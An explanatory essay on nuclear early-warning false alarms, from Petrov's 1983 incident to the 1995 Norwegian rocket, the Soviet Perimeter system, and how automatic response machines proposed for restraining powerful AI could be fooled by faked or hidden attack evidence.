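Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile. Four more warnings followed. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who commanded the centre near Moscow that checked these warnings, reported them as a false alarm.

*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) reconstructs the probable cause. The satellite viewed the American missile fields at a low angle, past the edge of the Earth, so that a rising missile would appear against black space. The long path through the atmosphere would also absorb most of the sunlight reflected from below. But that night the Sun, the satellite and a missile base in Montana lined up, and high clouds, above much of the absorbing air, probably reflected sunlight toward the satellite.

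All five warnings probably had this same cause, so the later ones did little to confirm the earlier ones. The Soviet Union apparently began using a second satellite position the next year. Satellites at both positions used infrared, but at least one position would be free of reflections at any moment. A second viewing angle can therefore remove an error caused by geometry, even if the sensors are of the same kind.

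Petrov reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. According to Physics Today, he also distrusted the new satellites, and the ground radars had detected nothing. The lack of radar detections was weaker evidence than it sounds, because Soviet radars gave at most about 15 minutes of warning and the satellites perhaps 30. Even in a real attack, the radars would have shown nothing for roughly the first 15 minutes after the satellite alert.

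Petrov's main argument, that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, would not stop a deliberate deception either. Someone able to insert false warnings could insert 500 as easily as five. A real attacker who knew that officers expected hundreds of missiles might also begin with a few, aimed at the leadership, so that officers would dismiss the warning. Petrov was right because a cloud had caused the false warnings, so they were not designed to look like a nuclear attack, as a deceiver's would be.

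Petrov's decision may also have mattered less than its fame suggests. *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) quotes the researcher Pavel Podvig, who says that warnings went up the chain of command automatically and that Petrov could neither order nor stop a launch. According to Podvig, Soviet leaders would have fired only after direct evidence of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. That requirement would have prevented a launch in response to the reflected sunlight even if Petrov had believed the warning.

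### A real rocket off Norway

A false alarm in January 1995 more closely resembled a staged scene. Russian radars detected a rocket rising from an island off Norway. NASA and Norwegian scientists had launched it to study the Northern Lights, but its speed and altitude resembled those of a Trident, an American missile launched from submarines. Its discarded third stage trailed it at about the same distance as a Trident's first stage would, and its nosecone came off at a similar height.

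The rocket was flying away from Russia, but it crossed the route that American land-based missiles would take to Moscow. A warhead exploding there could have blinded Russian radars before a larger attack.

The radars had measured a real object correctly. An infrared satellite watching the launch site would have detected a real rocket motor, so applying the two-sensor rule would have confirmed the launch without showing that it was harmless. The Russian leaders were probably reassured that no larger attack was under way because their satellites were watching the American missile fields and had detected no launches. Forden and colleagues inferred this, since Russia has never released the details.

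The same satellites could not have given that reassurance a few years later, because a satellite that is out of position detects no launches even when there are some. By 2000, many had failed, and the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that the network worked for no more than 17 hours a day.

### Faking an attack and faking quiet

A deceiver may want a system to detect an attack that is not happening or miss one that is. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains why one may be harder than the other. The paper considers how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to destroy them. Two of its proposals are speculative machines that respond automatically to evidence of an attack.

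An *active shield* is a weapon that can fire only if its owner has been attacked. *Automatic degradation* locks or destroys some of a country's own assets, such as its military data centres, if that country strikes first. Both give someone a motive to falsify evidence about whether an attack happened.

| Machine | Deceiver | What the deceiver fakes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active shield | Its owner | An enemy attack | The weapon unlocks for a first strike |
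| Active shield | The enemy | Quiet during a real attack | The weapon stays locked |
| Automatic degradation | The enemy | A first strike by the owner | The owner loses its assets |
| Automatic degradation | Its owner | Quiet during its own first strike | The owner avoids the penalty |

An enemy may need only jamming to make it appear that no attack is happening. If a shield unlocks when it receives a message confirming an attack, the enemy can jam the message without knowing what it contains.

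Forging the message is much harder if the sender authenticates it with a code calculated from a secret key, as Galileo's satellites do. A random guess at a 128-bit code succeeds about once in 3.4 × 10³⁸ attempts. The message also needs a time or serial number to prevent a replay.

As with ships' position reports, however, a valid code would not show that a message is true. In November 1979, NORAD's own computers sent the false warning, so any code on it would have been valid. A deceiver who can't forge the message may therefore try to fool the sensors behind it.

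With some physical sensors, it may instead be easier to fake an attack than to hide a real one. Any large enough blast will set off a machine that detects explosions with seismic sensors, but hiding a real blast means stopping vibrations that spread through the ground in every direction. Patell and Guest suggest the same may be true of sensors that detect radar or other emissions. This difference shrinks if the machine also checks the size, place and timing of the blast, or checks for a flash.

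The number of sensors that must agree matters too. Suppose a machine has n sensors and acts when at least k of them detect an attack. A deceiver must fool k sensors to trigger it, or silence n − k + 1 to keep it from acting. With five sensors:

| Detections needed | Sensors to fool for a false alarm | Sensors to silence to hide an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

The two numbers always add up to n + 1, so any rule that makes false alarms harder to cause also makes real attacks easier to hide. Under the two-sensor rule, a deceiver would have to fool both the satellites and the radars to produce a confirmed warning, but could prevent confirmation by blinding the radars alone.

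NORAD's constant test messages are a partial remedy, because operators have reason for concern if the messages suddenly stop. But a power cut can also stop them, so operators should investigate the silence rather than respond with a launch.

Patell and Guest think a narrower restriction might be harder to deceive. A missile that disables itself over a rival's territory has to determine only its own location, which is simpler than determining who started a war. But if it relied on satellite positioning alone, it could get a false position, as ships do.

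### The Perimeter system

The Soviet Union developed a partly automatic system called Perimeter in the 1980s. Its leaders feared that an American strike could kill them and destroy their communications before they ordered retaliation. According to the National Security Archive, the conditions for using it included nuclear detonations and a loss of contact with political and military leaders. A few officers in a deep bunker could then launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to missiles in their silos.

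This account relies on *The Dead Hand*, a 2009 book by the journalist David Hoffman. It describes people carrying out the final launch, so it does not support the popular idea of a machine that would have destroyed the world on its own. The archive says only that Perimeter may have been operational as late as the early 1990s, and that the Russian authorities would have to release documents to clarify how it evolved.

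If the account is right, the two conditions protected against different mistakes. Jamming, a severed cable or a power failure could cut off contact with the leaders, so loss of contact alone would be a dangerous trigger. Nuclear explosions are much harder to fake. But neither condition would identify the attacker, and a bomb that a third country set off in Moscow might satisfy both.

The officers in the bunker were a weaker safeguard than they might seem, because they would have had to decide when they could not reach the leaders, who might have told them the alarm was false. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, was uneasy that the system left launch orders to so few people and so much automation.

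Perimeter may also have reduced the pressure on leaders to fire on an uncertain warning. Leaders who expected officers to retaliate even if the leaders died could have waited longer for evidence.

### How much to automate

Hart and Goldwater acknowledged that no group of people could combine readings from satellites and radars around the world in a few minutes without computers. Supporters of further automation want to process this data even faster, which could give a president more time to think. The National Interest's *How to Buy Decision-Making Time During a Nuclear Attack* describes plans to connect sensors on land, at sea and in space to form one picture of an attack.

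In 1979, officers outside NORAD recognised the false warning because they had readings that NORAD's computers had not processed. If a new network replaced those separate feeds, every command post would depend on the same data, and one false report could reach them all with nothing to contradict it.

Officials have long presented human judgement as the main safeguard. Brown told Carter that the 1979 alarm had vindicated a design that let people override computer mistakes. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment does not limit how much of the evidence a machine may select or interpret before the decision.

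A story about Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, shows why independent evidence matters. His military assistant, William Odom, woke him to report a Soviet attack, then called again to say that 2,200 missiles were on their way. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to retaliate, but a minute before he planned to call the president, Odom told him that other warning systems had detected nothing. Those readings, rather than Brzezinski's judgement, exposed the false alarm, and he had waited long enough to hear about them. Accounts disagree on whether this happened in November 1979 or June 1980.

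People can also dismiss a real attack as a false alarm. Hart and Goldwater noticed confusion at the command posts after officers had recognised the June 1980 warning as false, and asked whether the same officers could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. A deceiver might cause several harmless false alarms so that officers dismiss a later, real warning.

How much automation is acceptable depends on what the system does with a warning. Hayes (2026), in *ANALYSIS OF USSTRATCOM STRATEGIC INSTRUCTION 534-16*, examines a 2011 instruction from the US nuclear command. For short-range missiles aimed at forces in a war zone, the instruction prioritizes speed and allows more false reports, because the troops have little time to react. It requires warnings of nuclear attack on North America to be unambiguous. A false warning of that kind could lead to a nuclear strike that nobody can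 undo, which is far worse than troops taking shelter for a few minutes unnecessarily.

### The cost of waiting

An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive. Cold War satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes of warning and long-range radars about 15, so a president who waited for radar confirmation would have lost 10 to 15 minutes. Submarines can fire from much closer. When a radar misidentified a falling rocket body as a submarine's missile in October 1979, Colonel Odom wondered how to use the "remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

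Waiting is still usually the better choice. The United States had four serious alarms in 1979 and 1980, all false. If that rate of two a year continued and a real attack came once in 50 years, only about 1 serious alarm in 100 would be real. A country that responded too late to the real attack could lose its land-based missiles and perhaps its leaders, but firing in response to a false alarm would start the nuclear war the system was meant to deter.

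How much a country loses by waiting to confirm a warning depends on what would survive a first strike. A country with missiles on hidden submarines can retaliate after the first explosions, while one that keeps most of its missiles in known silos is under more pressure to launch before they are hit. Forden and colleagues saw this danger in Russia in 2000, and the Jamestown Foundation sees a similar risk in China, which is developing the ability to counterattack before incoming warheads explode. Making forces harder to destroy would reduce the pressure to launch early without requiring anyone to trust a faster warning.

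Commanders can order some precautions before a warning is confirmed because they can reverse them. The bomber crews who started their engines in June 1980, for example, could shut them down again. Afterwards, Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor readings, under most conditions, before alerting the crews.

Even reversible steps can alarm the other side. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the 1979 error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". In 1980, reporters asked whether Soviet officers might detect an American alert and respond with one of their own, which would seem to confirm the original false warning. A US defence official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

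An automatic response can include a delay during which people may stop it. Patell and Guest point to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which a formal complaint would restore UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A similar pause before automatic degradation would give people time to discover that the trigger was forged, but a country that really had struck first could use that time to disable the penalty. Sanctions can wait for a vote because governments can lift them later. A destroyed data centre is harder to restore, and a missile warning leaves minutes at most to respond.
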